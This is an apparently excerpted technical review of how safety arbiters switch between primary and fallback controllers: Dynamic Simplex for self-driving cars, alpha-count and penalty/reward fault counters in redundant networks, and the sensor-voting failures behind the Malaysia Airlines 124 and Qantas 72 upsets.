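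To compare returning control with waiting, the arbiter uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many possible futures:

1. The search starts from the present state, with one branch for switching and one for staying.
2. It follows a branch forward, drawing the next change in weather, traffic, cameras or alarms from models of how often such changes occur. It favours branches that have scored well but also tries neglected ones.
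3. When it reaches a state it hasn't visited, it makes random choices until the end of the planning period, which covers the next three stretches of road.
4. It adds up the rewards, giving later ones less weight, and uses the total to update its estimate for each choice along the way.

The arbiter repeats this 500 times and picks the action with the best expected total. A decision takes 0.94 seconds on average, which would be too slow for a takeover but is acceptable while the fallback is driving. If conditions change during the search, the arbiter restarts it.

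Two monitors supply the alarms. One reports a blocked camera when dark patches cover more than 10% of the image. The other uses a second neural network trained to reconstruct familiar scenes. Poor reconstructions suggest an unfamiliar scene, and the monitor raises an alarm once enough of this evidence builds up over successive images.

Fixed rules also allow control to return on main roads, overpasses and freeways, but not at junctions, on roundabouts or during lane changes. Before the switch, the incoming controller briefly runs in shadow mode to catch up with the state of the car.

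### Results on the road

Luo and colleagues compared Dynamic Simplex with four alternatives: each controller alone, a one-way Simplex that never returned control, and a two-way version that used the quick score in both directions. All five drove each of four tracks 30 times, first with working cameras and then with a centre camera that became blocked, temporarily or permanently. The table shows how many of the 120 runs in each condition were unfinished.

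| Arrangement | Cameras working | Temporary blockages | Permanent blockage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 32 | 34 | 72 |
| Fallback alone | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| One-way Simplex | 31 | 30 | 31 |
| Two-way, quick score only | 3 | 21 | 33 |
| Dynamic Simplex | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The fallback failed every run on the suburban track, and so did one-way Simplex, which had permanently handed it control of the car. Switching permanently to a fallback is a poor choice when the fallback can't complete the task. Returning control based on the quick score worked almost as well as planning when the cameras were working properly, but far worse when they weren't.

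The researchers also scored each run from 0 to 1. Half the score was for the share of the route completed, and a quarter each was for avoiding other vehicles and other objects. Dynamic Simplex had a median score of 1 on every track in all three conditions. With a permanent blockage, the version using only the quick score fell below 1 on three of the four tracks.

With working cameras, Dynamic Simplex returned control to the network an average of 1.9 times per run, compared with 3.3 for the quick score. With temporary blockages, it returned control slightly more often than the quick score, 3.45 times against 2.95, and still finished more runs. The difference in switching may be partly because crashes end runs early, leaving less time to switch. Planning lengthened trips on the downtown track, where the median was 152 seconds instead of 129, but one-way Simplex took 251.

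### If the forecast is wrong

These experiments hardly tested how the planner performs when its forecasts are wrong. The planner predicted temporary blockages with the same kind of formula that the researchers used to generate them, and it treated changes in weather and traffic as random because they were random in the simulator. A real car's forecasts would not match the world in this way.

If the planner predicts clear weather and returns control just before heavy rain, the arbiter should take control away again when the weather changes, so the mistake causes two extra switches and a short period of added risk. But the quick score and the planner rely on the same estimates of collision risk. If those estimates are too low for heavy rain, the planner will return control and the quick score will leave it there. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can formally verify their data-driven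 approach, and they expect real systems to add proven conditions for a takeover. An overly pessimistic forecast is also a problem because it keeps the fallback driving in places like the suburban track.

When the search ran 100 simulations per decision instead of 500, the average safety score fell from 1 to 0.95 and the average number of switches rose from 5.4 to 6.25. When the researchers removed the fixed rules about where to switch, the planner failed to finish four of 30 freeway runs, whereas it had finished every run with the rules in place. They suspect that changing controllers at high speed destabilised the car, a danger that the planner's scores evidently didn't reflect.

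### A learned rule with no memory

Software can also learn when to switch in both directions. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) gave the software a point for every step the primary controller was in charge, and a penalty for violating safety large enough to cancel all the points it could collect. They proved that if any safe switching rule exists, at least one optimal rule depends only on the current state.

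In 100 simulated trials in which one aircraft followed another among obstacles, the learned rule kept the primary controller in charge 89% of the time, compared with 48% for a standard method that predicts all the positions the aircraft could reach. For a simpler vehicle avoiding a single obstacle, the learned rule did worse than the standard method, keeping the primary controller in charge about 53% of the time compared with 78%. Neither method had a safety violation in either set of trials.

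The proof assumes that the state includes everything that affects what happens next, which would make a record of past failures unnecessary. A hidden fault in the primary controller breaks that assumption. A sound controller and a faulty one can then be in the same visible state, and their records may be the only way to tell them apart.

### Calibrating the threshold

Neural Simplex and Dynamic Simplex both act on predictions without measuring how reliable they are. Conformal prediction can measure this. Researchers were using it in safety filters by 2023, and more recent work uses it to decide when the fallback should take over. The method compares a model's predictions with known outcomes in a set of calibration cases, finds the error that only a chosen share of those cases, such as 6%, exceed, and uses that error as a safety margin for later predictions. The chosen rate holds on average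 if new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) applies this to a robot that must not spill a bottle. The arbiter accepts a short sequence of actions only if the predicted risk of a spill is below a calibrated threshold, and otherwise calls the fallback. Under the same assumption, the chance of accepting a sequence that causes a spill is at most the chosen rate. This limits missed faults but not false trips, since an arbiter that rejected every sequence would also meet the limit.

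*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) calibrates the takeover point for a simulated car overtaking on a highway. The primary controller ignored other vehicles and crashed or left the road in 46% of runs. The fallback was a learned controller without a safety proof, so the researchers ran it from 10,000 sampled states to measure how far its predicted safety exceeded its actual safety.

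Tabbara and colleagues trained five versions of the fallback and its predictor, and tested each in 50 runs. With the error rate set at 6%, the violation rate ranged from 2% to 22%. The worst version had the largest safety margin and therefore the most cautious arbiter. The researchers think the early takeovers put the fallback in situations it had rarely met in training. Combining the five versions gave a violation rate of 4%.

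Early takeovers also undermine the statistical guarantee. A new threshold changes when the fallback takes over, which changes the states the car visits, so the calibration cases no longer represent those states. In a second stage, the researchers therefore fix the switching rule, run complete new drives and count the failures. By their formula, two failures in 50 drives would give an expected safety rate of about 94%, with a 5% chance that the true rate is below about 88%. That estimate applies only to the controllers they tested. Neural Simplex changes its primary controller during operation, so an engineer would have to repeat the drives after retraining.

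This calibration doesn't change the conditions for returning control. The car's arbiter uses the same threshold in both directions and keeps no record, so control returns as soon as the predicted safety is high enough. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does use past failures to adjust the safety margin on a single controller's commands. After every step, the software relaxes the margin slightly if the prediction was accurate enough and tightens it if the error was too large. If a safety violation followed the error, it tightens the margin further, in proportion to the severity.

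Suppose the target rate is 10%. Nine accurate steps then undo the tightening from one harmless error. If the designer weights severity by a factor of ten, it takes 109 accurate steps to undo the tightening from the worst possible violation.

Wu and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation stays at or below the target even if conditions change, as long as some command always satisfies the tightened limit. In a simulation of a car climbing out of a valley, with a 10% target, violations occurred in 1.5% of steps, compared with 6.0% for a version that ignored severity. The software tightens the margin only after an error, so it can't prevent the first violation. It also never transfers control to a fallback. A designer who wanted to use the margin, which shrinks slowly after an error, to demote the controller would still have to choose the margin size that triggers demotion.

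## Counting faults until a component is removed

Designers of fault-tolerant computers have long used count-and-threshold rules to decide when to stop using a component that keeps failing. In these systems, the primary controller is one of several redundant parts, such as a computer on a car's internal network, and the fallback is the remaining parts or a spare.

### Three kinds of fault

*Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) sorts hardware faults by where they come from and how long they last. A transient fault is temporary and comes from outside the component, as when electromagnetic interference corrupts a message. An intermittent fault is also temporary, but it comes from a defect inside the component that causes errors only under certain conditions, as when a cracked joint loses contact during vibration. A permanent fault, such as a worn-out part, is active all the time.

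A single failure looks the same from outside whether the fault is transient or intermittent. After a transient fault, a component works as well as before once the system has corrected its data. A component with an intermittent fault will fail again, and the defect may become permanent.

Removing a component after one failure is usually a mistake. *Optimal Discrimination between Transient and Permanent Faults* (Pizza, Strigini and colleagues, 1998) cites published measurements in which transient faults were between 4 and 1,000 times as frequent as permanent ones. Even at the lowest ratio, four out of five of these removals would be of components with no permanent fault. The paper adds that airlines and telecommunications companies commonly replace modules in which the repair shop then finds no permanent fault. A spacecraft that removed components this way could run out of spares.

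False trips also use up redundancy. When three computers vote on every result, two healthy ones can outvote a faulty one. If the system has discarded a healthy computer, a disagreement between the remaining two shows that there is a fault but not which computer has it.

Waiting too long is dangerous as well, because a second component may fail while the faulty one is still in service. *Online Diagnosis and Recovery* (Serafini, Bondavalli and Suri, 2007) modelled a system of four computers that could survive only one fault at a time. The choice of limits changed the expected time to failure by as much as a factor of ten. Removing a computer after its first faulty check did much worse than allowing ten faulty checks, but the settings that waited longest weren't the best either.

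### The alpha-count rule

Bondavalli, Chiaradonna, Di Giandomenico and Grandoni (1997), in *Discriminating fault rate and persistency to improve fault treatment*, proposed a count-and-threshold rule called alpha-count. It is meant to keep components that have had only transient faults and quickly remove the rest. After each check of a component, the system updates its score:

- After a failure, it adds 1.
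- After a success, it multiplies the score by *K*, a number between 0 and 1.

The component trips when its score passes a threshold. Suppose *K* is 0.9 and the threshold is 2.5. If the component fails at every third step, the two successes in between multiply its score by 0.81 before the next failure adds 1. The table shows the score just after each failure.

| Failures occur | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
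|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every third step | 1 | 1.81 | 2.47 | 3.00 (trips) | |
| Every fifth step | 1 | 1.66 | 2.09 | 2.37 | 2.55 (trips) |
| Every sixth step | 1 | 1.59 | 1.94 | 2.15 | 2.27 |

The component that fails at every sixth step never trips. Its score keeps rising, but by less each time, and it levels off at 2.44. At that point the five successes between failures take away as much as each failure adds. In general, the score of a component that fails at every *n*th step levels off at

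1/(1 − *K*^(*n*−1)),

and the component eventually trips only if this is above the threshold. *K* and the threshold together therefore fix the failure rate that the system will put up with.

| *K* | Threshold | Failures in a row that cause a trip | Lowest regular failure rate that causes a trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 step in 5 |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 step in 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 step in 51 |
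| 0.9 | 4.5 | 5 | 1 step in 3 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 5 | 1 step in 5 |

The settings in the top and bottom rows allow the same long-run failure rate, but with the higher threshold and slower fading, a component can fail four times in a row without tripping, instead of twice. However, a component that fails at every fifth step also takes longer to trip, at step 41 instead of step 21.

Up-down counters handle success differently. Ozdemir, Seiler and Balas describe them as common in aerospace (*Wind Turbine Fault Detection Using Counter-Based Residual Thresholding*). The patent *Aircraft fault monitoring system and method* describes, as prior art, a version in which *N* fault-free checks cancel one fault. Because the count falls at a constant rate, *N* alone determines how frequent regular failures must be to cause a trip, and the threshold affects only how long that takes.

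A stricter condition is to count only consecutive failures, as *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection* (2025) does for redundant inputs to a control system. One good reading resets the count to zero, and an input that reaches the limit is permanently excluded. With a limit of three, an input that is wrong every other time is never excluded, whereas alpha-count with the settings in the illustration would remove it at its third failure.

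### When failures come at random

*A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016) reports a proof that a component with a permanent or intermittent fault will eventually reach any finite threshold. The component that fails at every sixth step and never trips seems to contradict this, but real failures are seldom so evenly spaced. If they come at random, three of them will eventually occur close enough together to push the score past 2.5.

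The same is true of a healthy component hit by random transients, so what matters is how long each kind runs before it trips. With *K* at 0.9 and the threshold at 2.5, a component that fails at random in one step out of a thousand trips after about 75 million steps on average. One that fails ten times as often trips roughly a thousand times sooner, because a trip usually takes three failures close together. Alpha-count can therefore separate the two kinds well if their failure rates are far enough apart.

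*Threshold-based mechanisms to discriminate transient from intermittent faults* (Chiaradonna, Di Giandomenico and Grandoni, 2000) analysed two versions of alpha-count, first with randomly timed faults and then with more realistic patterns. It used two measures, which Serafini, Bondavalli and Suri explain. One is the delay between a faulty component's first failure and its removal. The other is the share of a healthy component's useful life that is wasted when the system removes it by mistake. If a component would have stayed healthy for ten years and the system removes it after four, the wasted share is 60%.

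Raising the threshold reduces this waste but lengthens the delay, and slower fading does the reverse. The analysis also assumed that no error lasts longer than one check, but on a fast network one disturbance can spoil many checks in a row.

### Adding a second threshold

Basic alpha-count either keeps a component in full use or removes it. Grandoni and Chiaradonna (1998), in *A new heuristic to discriminate between transient and intermittent faults*, found that adding a second threshold improves its performance and makes it easier to tune. When a component's score passes the lower threshold, the system stops using the component but gives it a chance to return. If the component keeps failing and its score reaches the upper threshold, the system marks it for replacement.

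Suppose the thresholds are 2.5 and 4.5, *K* is still 0.9, and a suspended component returns when its score falls below 2.5. A component that fails at every third step is suspended at its fourth failure and reaches the upper threshold at its tenth. One that fails at every fifth step never scores more than 2.91, and so never reaches the upper threshold. It ends up suspended for two steps in every five, which is the chatter that hysteresis is meant to prevent. If the score had to fall below 1.5 before a component returned, this one would stay suspended, because its score wouldn't fall that far between failures.

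The system can update a suspended component's score only if the component keeps running, so the system needs something like the shadow mode in Neural Simplex.

### Calculating the probability directly

Alpha-count's score can't be read directly as a probability. Pizza and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule after every check to update the probability that a component is permanently faulty, then apply a cost rule like Elkan's to decide whether to remove it. Because the two steps are separate, the system can change its decision when the stakes change, for example when only one spare is left.

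The main example is a computer that repeats a task 20 times a second. With transient faults ten times as common as permanent ones, a single failure after a long clean run raised the probability of a permanent fault to about 10%. With transient faults a hundred times as common, the figure was about 3%. Two failures in a row made a permanent fault almost certain in both cases. Isolated failures also pushed the probability towards certainty when there were fewer than about 16 successes for each failure.

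These results depend on the assumption that a transient fault is usually over by the next check, 50 milliseconds later. A lightning strike can disturb an aircraft's network for 40 milliseconds at a time, and some networks check their computers every 2.5 milliseconds. On such a network, the disturbance would cause 16 failures in a row, and a rule that removed a computer after two failures would remove it wrongly.

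### Penalties and rewards on a vehicle network

*A Tunable Add-On Diagnostic Protocol for Time-Triggered Systems* (2007) describes a fault counter for time-triggered networks, which Serafini, Suri and colleagues developed with partners from Audi, Fiat and Airbus. In these networks, each computer, or node, has a fixed slot in every round for sending its messages. A missing or garbled message counts as a failure. The nodes exchange reports of which messages arrived and take a majority vote on each node, excluding that node's report on itself. The working nodes can therefore agree on which nodes failed without a central arbiter.

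Every node keeps a penalty and a reward counter for each node on the network, and updates them after each vote:

1. If the node failed, its penalty rises by a number of points that depends on how critical its work is, and its reward goes back to zero.
2. If the penalty reaches a limit *P*, the other nodes isolate it, which means that they ignore its messages.
3. If the node succeeded and has a penalty, its reward rises by one.
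4. If the reward reaches a limit *R*, both counters go back to zero.

Alpha-count reduces the score a little after every success, whereas here the whole penalty stays until the node completes *R* rounds without a failure, and then resets to zero. A node that always fails again before completing those *R* rounds will eventually be isolated, even if its failures are infrequent.

The points depend on how long a car or aircraft can do without the function. To set them, the researchers made nodes fail continuously and recorded the penalty reached by the end of the longest acceptable outage. With rounds of 2.5 milliseconds, *P* was 197 for the car and 17 for the aircraft.

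| Function | Acceptable outage | Points per failure | Failures before isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: steering or braking by wire | 20–50 ms | 40 | 5 |
| Car: stability control | 100–200 ms | 6 | 33 |
| Car: door control | 500–1,000 ms | 1 | 197 |
| Aircraft: flaps and landing gear | 50 ms | 1 | 17 |

A node that runs several functions gets the points of the most critical one. If a carmaker puts door control on the same computer as steering, door control also loses that computer after five failures.

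### Lightning and a blinking light

A short limit protects a critical function from a dead node but makes false trips more likely. Serafini and colleagues tested this with two disturbances that cars and aircraft should tolerate without isolating anything. For the car, a faulty relay on a blinking light disturbed the network for 10 milliseconds at a time, with 500 milliseconds between bursts. For the aircraft, a lightning strike caused a series of 40-millisecond bursts, at first 160 milliseconds apart and then further apart.

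The network wrongly isolated healthy nodes in every category. Door control nodes lasted 24.5 seconds before isolation, stability control nodes 4.6 seconds, steering and braking nodes 0.52 seconds, and the aircraft's nodes 0.205 seconds. One burst from the blinking light covers four rounds and gives a steering node 160 points, so the first failure in the next burst takes it past its limit of 197. The first lightning burst covers 16 rounds, one short of the aircraft's limit, and the seventeenth failure comes in the second burst.

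Isolating nodes at the first failure would have been worse, since a single disturbance would have shut out every node and forced the system to restart. But the tests also show a weakness in counting each node's failures separately. When every node fails in the same round, the most likely cause is something they share, such as the network cable or the weather, but the algorithm still penalizes each node as if it had failed alone. A designer could reduce the penalty for rounds when all the nodes fail, although the network would then respond more slowly if several nodes really had broken together.

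Serafini and colleagues suggest that for safety-critical functions it may be worth giving up some ability to catch intermittent faults to keep healthy nodes available. They also propose watching isolated nodes and letting them return after enough correct behaviour.

### How an isolated node returns

Serafini, Bondavalli and Suri worked out this return in detail. An isolated node keeps sending messages in its usual slots, and the other nodes keep checking them. To return, the node must complete a set number of rounds without a failure, and this number can differ from *R*. If the node fails during this period, it stays isolated.

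A returning node starts with a penalty above zero. If a door-control node returns with 100 penalty points, for example, 97 failures will isolate it again instead of 197, unless it first goes *R* rounds without failing, which clears its penalty. The system can also limit the number of recovery attempts. Once a node reaches that limit, the system latches it out until someone replaces it.

The clean period has to be much longer than the time between intermittent failures, or faulty nodes will pass the test by luck. Suppose failures occur at random, on average once every 1,000 hours in a healthy node and once every 10 hours in a faulty one. The table shows each node's chance of passing on a given attempt.

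| Clean period required | Healthy node passes | Faulty node passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million rounds (42 minutes) | 99.9% | 93% |
| 100 million rounds (69 hours) | 93% | 0.1% |

The shorter period hardly tests for an intermittent fault. The longer one does, but it keeps a wrongly isolated node out of service for almost three days of operation. Even a 0.1% chance per attempt adds up if a faulty node is allowed unlimited attempts, which is a reason to limit them.

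### Choosing the limits

The same problem arises in choosing *R*. If it is too low, the network clears a faulty node's record between failures. If it is too high, unrelated transients add up until they isolate a healthy node. Serafini, Bondavalli and Suri give a formula for the probability that a node's first failure leads to isolation before its record is cleared. When each failure adds one point, it is

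(1 − *d* × *q*)^(*P*−1),

where *d* is the probability that a fault clears up in any given round, and *q* is the probability that the node then stays clean long enough to reset its counters. The product *d* × *q* is the node's chance of escaping after each penalty point, and to be isolated it has to miss that chance *P* − 1 times.

Suppose *d* is 0.8 and *P* is 5. A healthy node almost always stays clean, so *q* is close to 1 and the probability of isolation is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If a faulty node has only a 10% chance of staying clean, its probability of isolation is 0.92⁴, or about 72%.

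For the car and aircraft prototypes, the researchers first set *R* to 1 million rounds, which reliably isolated faulty nodes only if their failures came a few minutes apart. They then calculated the results for other values and found that 100 million rounds worked better. At that setting, the network would isolate more than 99.9% of nodes whose intermittent faults came back every 10 hours on average. Healthy nodes would stay in the network more than 97% of the time after a first failure, except that safety-critical nodes would stay only about 78% of the time if transients struck every 100 hours.

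The length of a round matters too, because the algorithm counts failed checks, and one fault can make several checks fail. If the designers shortened the rounds without raising *P*, a brief disturbance could bring the penalty counter to its limit before the disturbance ended. Very long rounds also cause false trips, because they lengthen the clean period so much that the algorithm counts separate transients together.

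Sometimes no setting separates healthy nodes from faulty ones well. In one set of calculations, healthy nodes failed every 1,000 hours and faulty ones every hour, and an *R* equivalent to about 14 hours separated them well. When healthy nodes failed every 100 hours and faulty ones every 10, no tested setting kept more than 90% of healthy nodes while isolating more than 90% of faulty ones. The designer then has to decide whether it is worse to isolate a healthy node or keep a faulty one, or find a test that doesn't rely on how often nodes fail.

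## Two airliner upsets traced to how faulty sensor data was handled

Airliners carry several copies of their most important sensors, and flight software compares the copies to find any that have failed. A sensor and the electronics that process its signal make up a channel. In this section, the primary controller is the channel whose readings the aircraft normally acts on, the other channels are the fallback, and the arbiter is the software that decides which readings to use.

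The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced two in-flight upsets to the way software handled faulty sensor data. A Boeing 777 pitched up steeply after leaving Perth in 2005, and an Airbus A330 pitched down twice on its way there in 2008. In both cases the software had correctly stopped using a faulty sensor's readings, and the upset began when it started using them again.

### How three channels vote

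Angle of attack is the angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air. If it gets too high, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. Suppose three sensors measure this angle as 2.1°, 2.3° and 50.6°. The average is 18.3°, which is badly wrong even though two of the sensors are working. The middle value is 2.3°, and it would stay the same if the faulty sensor read 90°. If the faulty sensor read −40°, the middle value would be 2.1°. As long as two of the three sensors are right, the middle value can't fall outside the range of their readings.

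Using the middle value protects the aircraft from a bad reading but leaves the faulty channel in service. To remove the channel, the software needs a disagreement limit, the furthest a reading may be from the middle value. With an illustrative limit of 5°, the three sensors compare as follows.

| Sensor | Reading | Distance from middle value | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.6° | 48.3° | Yes |
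| 2 | 2.3° | 0° | No |
| 3 | 2.1° | 0.2° | No |

Measuring from the average instead would put all three sensors over the limit, because the two good ones are each about 16° from that average.

The software also needs a persistence limit, which is how long a disagreement must last before it counts as a fault. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), the A330's flight computers compared the angle-of-attack readings 25 times a second and excluded a channel for the rest of the flight if it disagreed for more than one second.

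A persistence limit has the same weakness as a count of consecutive failures. A one-second limit would never exclude a sensor that gave false readings for 0.9 seconds out of every second.

Voting also fails when two sensors give similar wrong readings. If the true angle is 2.3° and the readings are 2.3°, 9.0° and 9.2°, the middle value is 9.0°. The correct sensor is 6.7° away from that value, so the software excludes the only sensor that works.

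### Malaysia Airlines Flight 124

On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 was climbing on autopilot from Perth towards Kuala Lumpur. As it passed about 36,600 feet, its flight computers began to receive false acceleration readings in all three directions. Flight recorder data in the ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) show that the nose rose to about 18° above the horizon and the aircraft climbed to about 41,500 feet, at up to 10,560 feet per minute. Its airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots, and the stall warning went off.

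The pilots' displays showed the aircraft close to its maximum speed and close to a stall at the same time. The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose, and the aircraft descended 4,000 feet. When the crew briefly re-engaged the autopilot, the nose rose again, to 13°, and the aircraft climbed another 2,000 feet. They flew back to Perth by hand and landed safely. The ATSB's account mentions no injuries.

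The false accelerations came from the air data inertial reference unit, which calculates the aircraft's speed, position and movement. The 777's unit contained six accelerometers, six gyroscopes to measure rotation, and four processors. It could keep working after some of these parts failed, so airlines could postpone repairs.

### How a failed accelerometer came back

The ATSB found that the upset required a particular sequence of events:

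1. In June 2001, accelerometer 5 failed in a way that could produce high false values. The unit stopped using it.
2. The unit lost power and restarted, as it did whenever the aircraft's electrical system was shut down. A record of the failure was still in memory, but the unit's software didn't check it during start-up.
3. On the day of the upset, accelerometer 6 failed. The software correctly excluded it but at the same moment allowed accelerometer 5 back into the calculations for the flight controls.
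4. The unit sent the resulting accelerations to the flight computers and the autopilot, marked as valid.

When the software excluded another faulty part, it started using accelerometer 5 again. That accelerometer had been out of use for four years, and nobody had repaired it or decided that it was fit to return.

The unit calculates groundspeed and position from accelerations, and both stayed correct throughout. The ATSB concluded that the unit still had valid acceleration data internally, and that the problem arose when it processed accelerations for output. One part of the software was therefore using a failed sensor while another part was still getting correct results.

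The error had been in every version of the software. In version 03, other functions happened to suppress its effect. Version 04, released in December 1998, changed those functions to make the units easier to repair in a workshop, which exposed the error again. From then on, the software could also detect a temporary hardware failure and reinstate the part if it found no further problem. This is a reasonable way to handle transient faults, but it requires the software to identify which parts have failed permanently.

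Tests had not revealed the error because none reproduced the whole sequence. An engineer would have had to make one accelerometer fail with a high output, restart the unit, and then make a second one fail while the first was still giving high values.

### Four years without a repair

The aircraft kept a lasting record of the first failure only for maintenance staff, in a message that Boeing describes as latched. The airline had to replace the unit only if further failures produced a separate status message for the pilots, and it then had three days to do so. Boeing told the ATSB that replacing a unit before the status message appeared was an economic decision rather than a safety one.

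Meanwhile, one of the unit's processors failed in November 2004 and a gyroscope failed in May 2005. Neither failure produced a new kind of message, because the original message already covered them. A mechanic who saw that message in July 2005 could not have told from it alone that three parts had failed instead of one.

Johnson and Holloway use the flight as their case study in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*. Masking means a system keeps working so well after a failure that its users don't notice the failure. Backup parts exist to do this, but masking also lets a part the system has stopped using stay installed for years. If the airline had replaced the unit in 2001, the software error could not have brought a failed accelerometer back into use.

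### A safeguard that seemed unnecessary

The 777 also had a separate backup unit with its own accelerometers. The flight computer compared the two units' accelerations and used a middle value to limit extreme ones, which the ATSB found reduced the severity of the first pitching movement.

Boeing had added this check during development to moderate false outputs from the main unit. Later analysis and testing indicated that such outputs could not occur, but Boeing kept the check anyway. The analysis was wrong, and the check worked because it didn't depend on the main unit's record of which sensors were healthy.

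### Rarity and correction

The ATSB gives no probability for the failure. The unit's manufacturer searched its records and found four other cases in which two accelerometers had failed in the same unit. None had led to reports of false output. Most failed accelerometers read zero, but accelerometer 5 read high. The same software error could therefore be harmless or dangerous, depending on how the accelerometer had failed.

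Four weeks after the upset, the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to install version 03, the older software in which other functions suppressed the error. The manufacturer then wrote version 08, which removed the error. Engineers tested the new version by making several parts fail, restarting the unit and checking its outputs. Boeing also advised airlines not to fly with the backup unit out of service, and later added a checklist for unreliable airspeed. The 777 hadn't had one because its designers expected the unit's redundant parts to prevent the problem.

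The flight shows why a latch must be stored in memory that survives a restart. Every function that uses the sensor has to check that memory before it starts work. Otherwise, switching the power off and on unintentionally returns an excluded sensor to use.

A designer might instead test every sensor at start-up and use those that pass. This would catch a sensor that is always wrong, but one with an intermittent fault, like the unit on the Qantas flight, could pass the test and fail again in the air.

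### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 303 passengers and 12 crew. It had three air data inertial reference units, each connected to its own angle-of-attack sensor. At 12:40 local time, unit 1 began sending short bursts of false data, or spikes. The ATSB concluded that the unit was probably attaching the value of one measurement to the label of another.

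The unit marked most of its data on the aircraft's position and orientation as invalid, so other systems could ignore it, but it sent the false angles of attack as valid. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots received a stream of contradictory warnings about stalling and flying too fast.

Two minutes later, the flight computers moved the elevators (the tail surfaces that control pitch), and the nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon. The captain pulled back on the control stick immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. The movement threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. Less than three minutes after the first pitch-down, the nose dropped again, to 3.5° below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 400 feet.

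At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, twelve of them seriously, and another 39 received hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened. The crew diverted to Learmonth, Western Australia, and landed about 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

### The angle-of-attack algorithm

For most measurements, the A330's computers used the middle value from the three units. Airbus treated angle of attack differently because sensor 1 was on the left side of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When the aircraft slipped sideways through the air, the two sensors on the right could give the same wrong reading, which would make the middle value wrong.

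The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, which gave them one reading from each side. They used all three sensors only to look for faults. In simplified form, the procedure that the ATSB describes worked like this:

1. Compare each sensor's reading with the middle value.
2. If sensors 1 and 2 are both close to the middle value, use their average, but limit how quickly that average can change.
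3. If either of them is too far from the middle value, ignore the current readings and use the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
4. If a sensor disagrees for more than one second, exclude its unit's air data for the rest of the flight. If the excluded sensor is 1 or 2, use sensor 3 in its place.
5. When the 1.2 seconds are over, take a new average and use it once without comparing the readings or limiting the change. Then return to normal operation.

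Step 3 is an override and step 4 is a demotion.

If a sensor got stuck at a false value, the computers excluded it after one second. The remembered value lasted 1.2 seconds, which covered the gap until they could use sensor 3. Airbus chose that limit because it considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could rely on an old angle of attack while manoeuvring. It also required the computers to take a new reading before they could remember a value again, so that they couldn't keep using an old one indefinitely.

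The table shows how the algorithm handled different faults in sensor 1. In each case, the fault begins at time zero.

| Fault in sensor 1 | After 1 second | Readings used at 1.2 seconds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck at a false value | Computers exclude unit 1 | Sensors 2 and 3 | Safe |
| One short spike | Unit 1 stays in service | Sensors 1 and 2, both correct | Safe |
| Two short spikes, both over by 1.2 seconds | Unit 1 stays in service | Sensors 1 and 2, both correct | Safe |
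| Two short spikes, the second present at 1.2 seconds | Unit 1 stays in service | Sensors 1 and 2, with sensor 1 wrong | Possible pitch-down |

The last case got past both protections. Neither spike lasted long enough for the computers to exclude the unit, and the second was present at the one moment when they didn't compare the sensors.

### From a false reading to a pitch-down

Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation. The computers were using an angle of attack of 2.3° when a spike raised sensor 1's reading to 50.6°. They ignored the spike and kept using 2.3°. The spike ended in less than a second, so unit 1 stayed in service.

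When the 1.2 seconds ran out, sensor 1 was giving 50.6° again. The computers averaged this with the 2.3° from sensor 2 and got about 26°. A real angle of attack that high would have risked a stall, so the computers pushed the nose down. One stall protection contributed 4° of elevator movement, and a second mechanism, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added 6°.

The second spike lasted about 0.4 seconds beyond the end of the 1.2-second period. The pitch-down command lasted longer, about 1.8 seconds, because of the limit on how quickly the average could change. That limit normally softened the effect of a sudden false reading, but here it was not applied until after the false reading had got through, and it then slowed the return to the correct value.

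A larger error might have done less harm, because the computers would have switched to simpler control rules without the stall protection if the average of the two sensor readings had exceeded 30°. With sensor 2 at 2.3°, sensor 1 would have had to read more than 57.7°.

Almost none of the spikes affected the aircraft's path. The flight recorder stored only one of the 16 readings the unit sent each second, yet it captured 29 spikes of 50.6° in about 12 minutes. The algorithm treated each spike as a new event, so the unit could produce any number of them without being excluded. A fading count, like those designers use for redundant computers, would have added the spikes together.

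### Healthy computers lose authority

The software did demote components during the flight, but the wrong ones. Each flight computer had two halves that made the same calculations and compared their results. The halves read the sensors at slightly different times, so when a spike got through, they briefly calculated different elevator positions, and the software classified the mismatch as a fault in the computer.

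During the first pitch-down, computer 1 lost control of the elevators and its position as master. Computer 3 took over as master but developed the same disagreement and shut down, leaving computer 2 in charge. About two minutes later, the crew followed the instructions on their display and reset computer 3. At the second pitch-down, computer 2 lost its elevator role, and computer 3 took over and failed again. Computer 1 then became master again, but its earlier fault limited it to the simpler control rules.

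The ATSB found that these faults were consistent with how the computers were designed to work, and found no technical fault in the flight control system that could have started the elevator movements. Each computer that took over received the same bad input. Resetting computer 3 didn't help because unit 1 was still sending spikes.

These demotions did help in one way, because the simpler control rules had no stall protection, which was one of the two mechanisms that had pushed the nose down. The ATSB concluded that there was limited potential for further pitch-downs as severe as the first.

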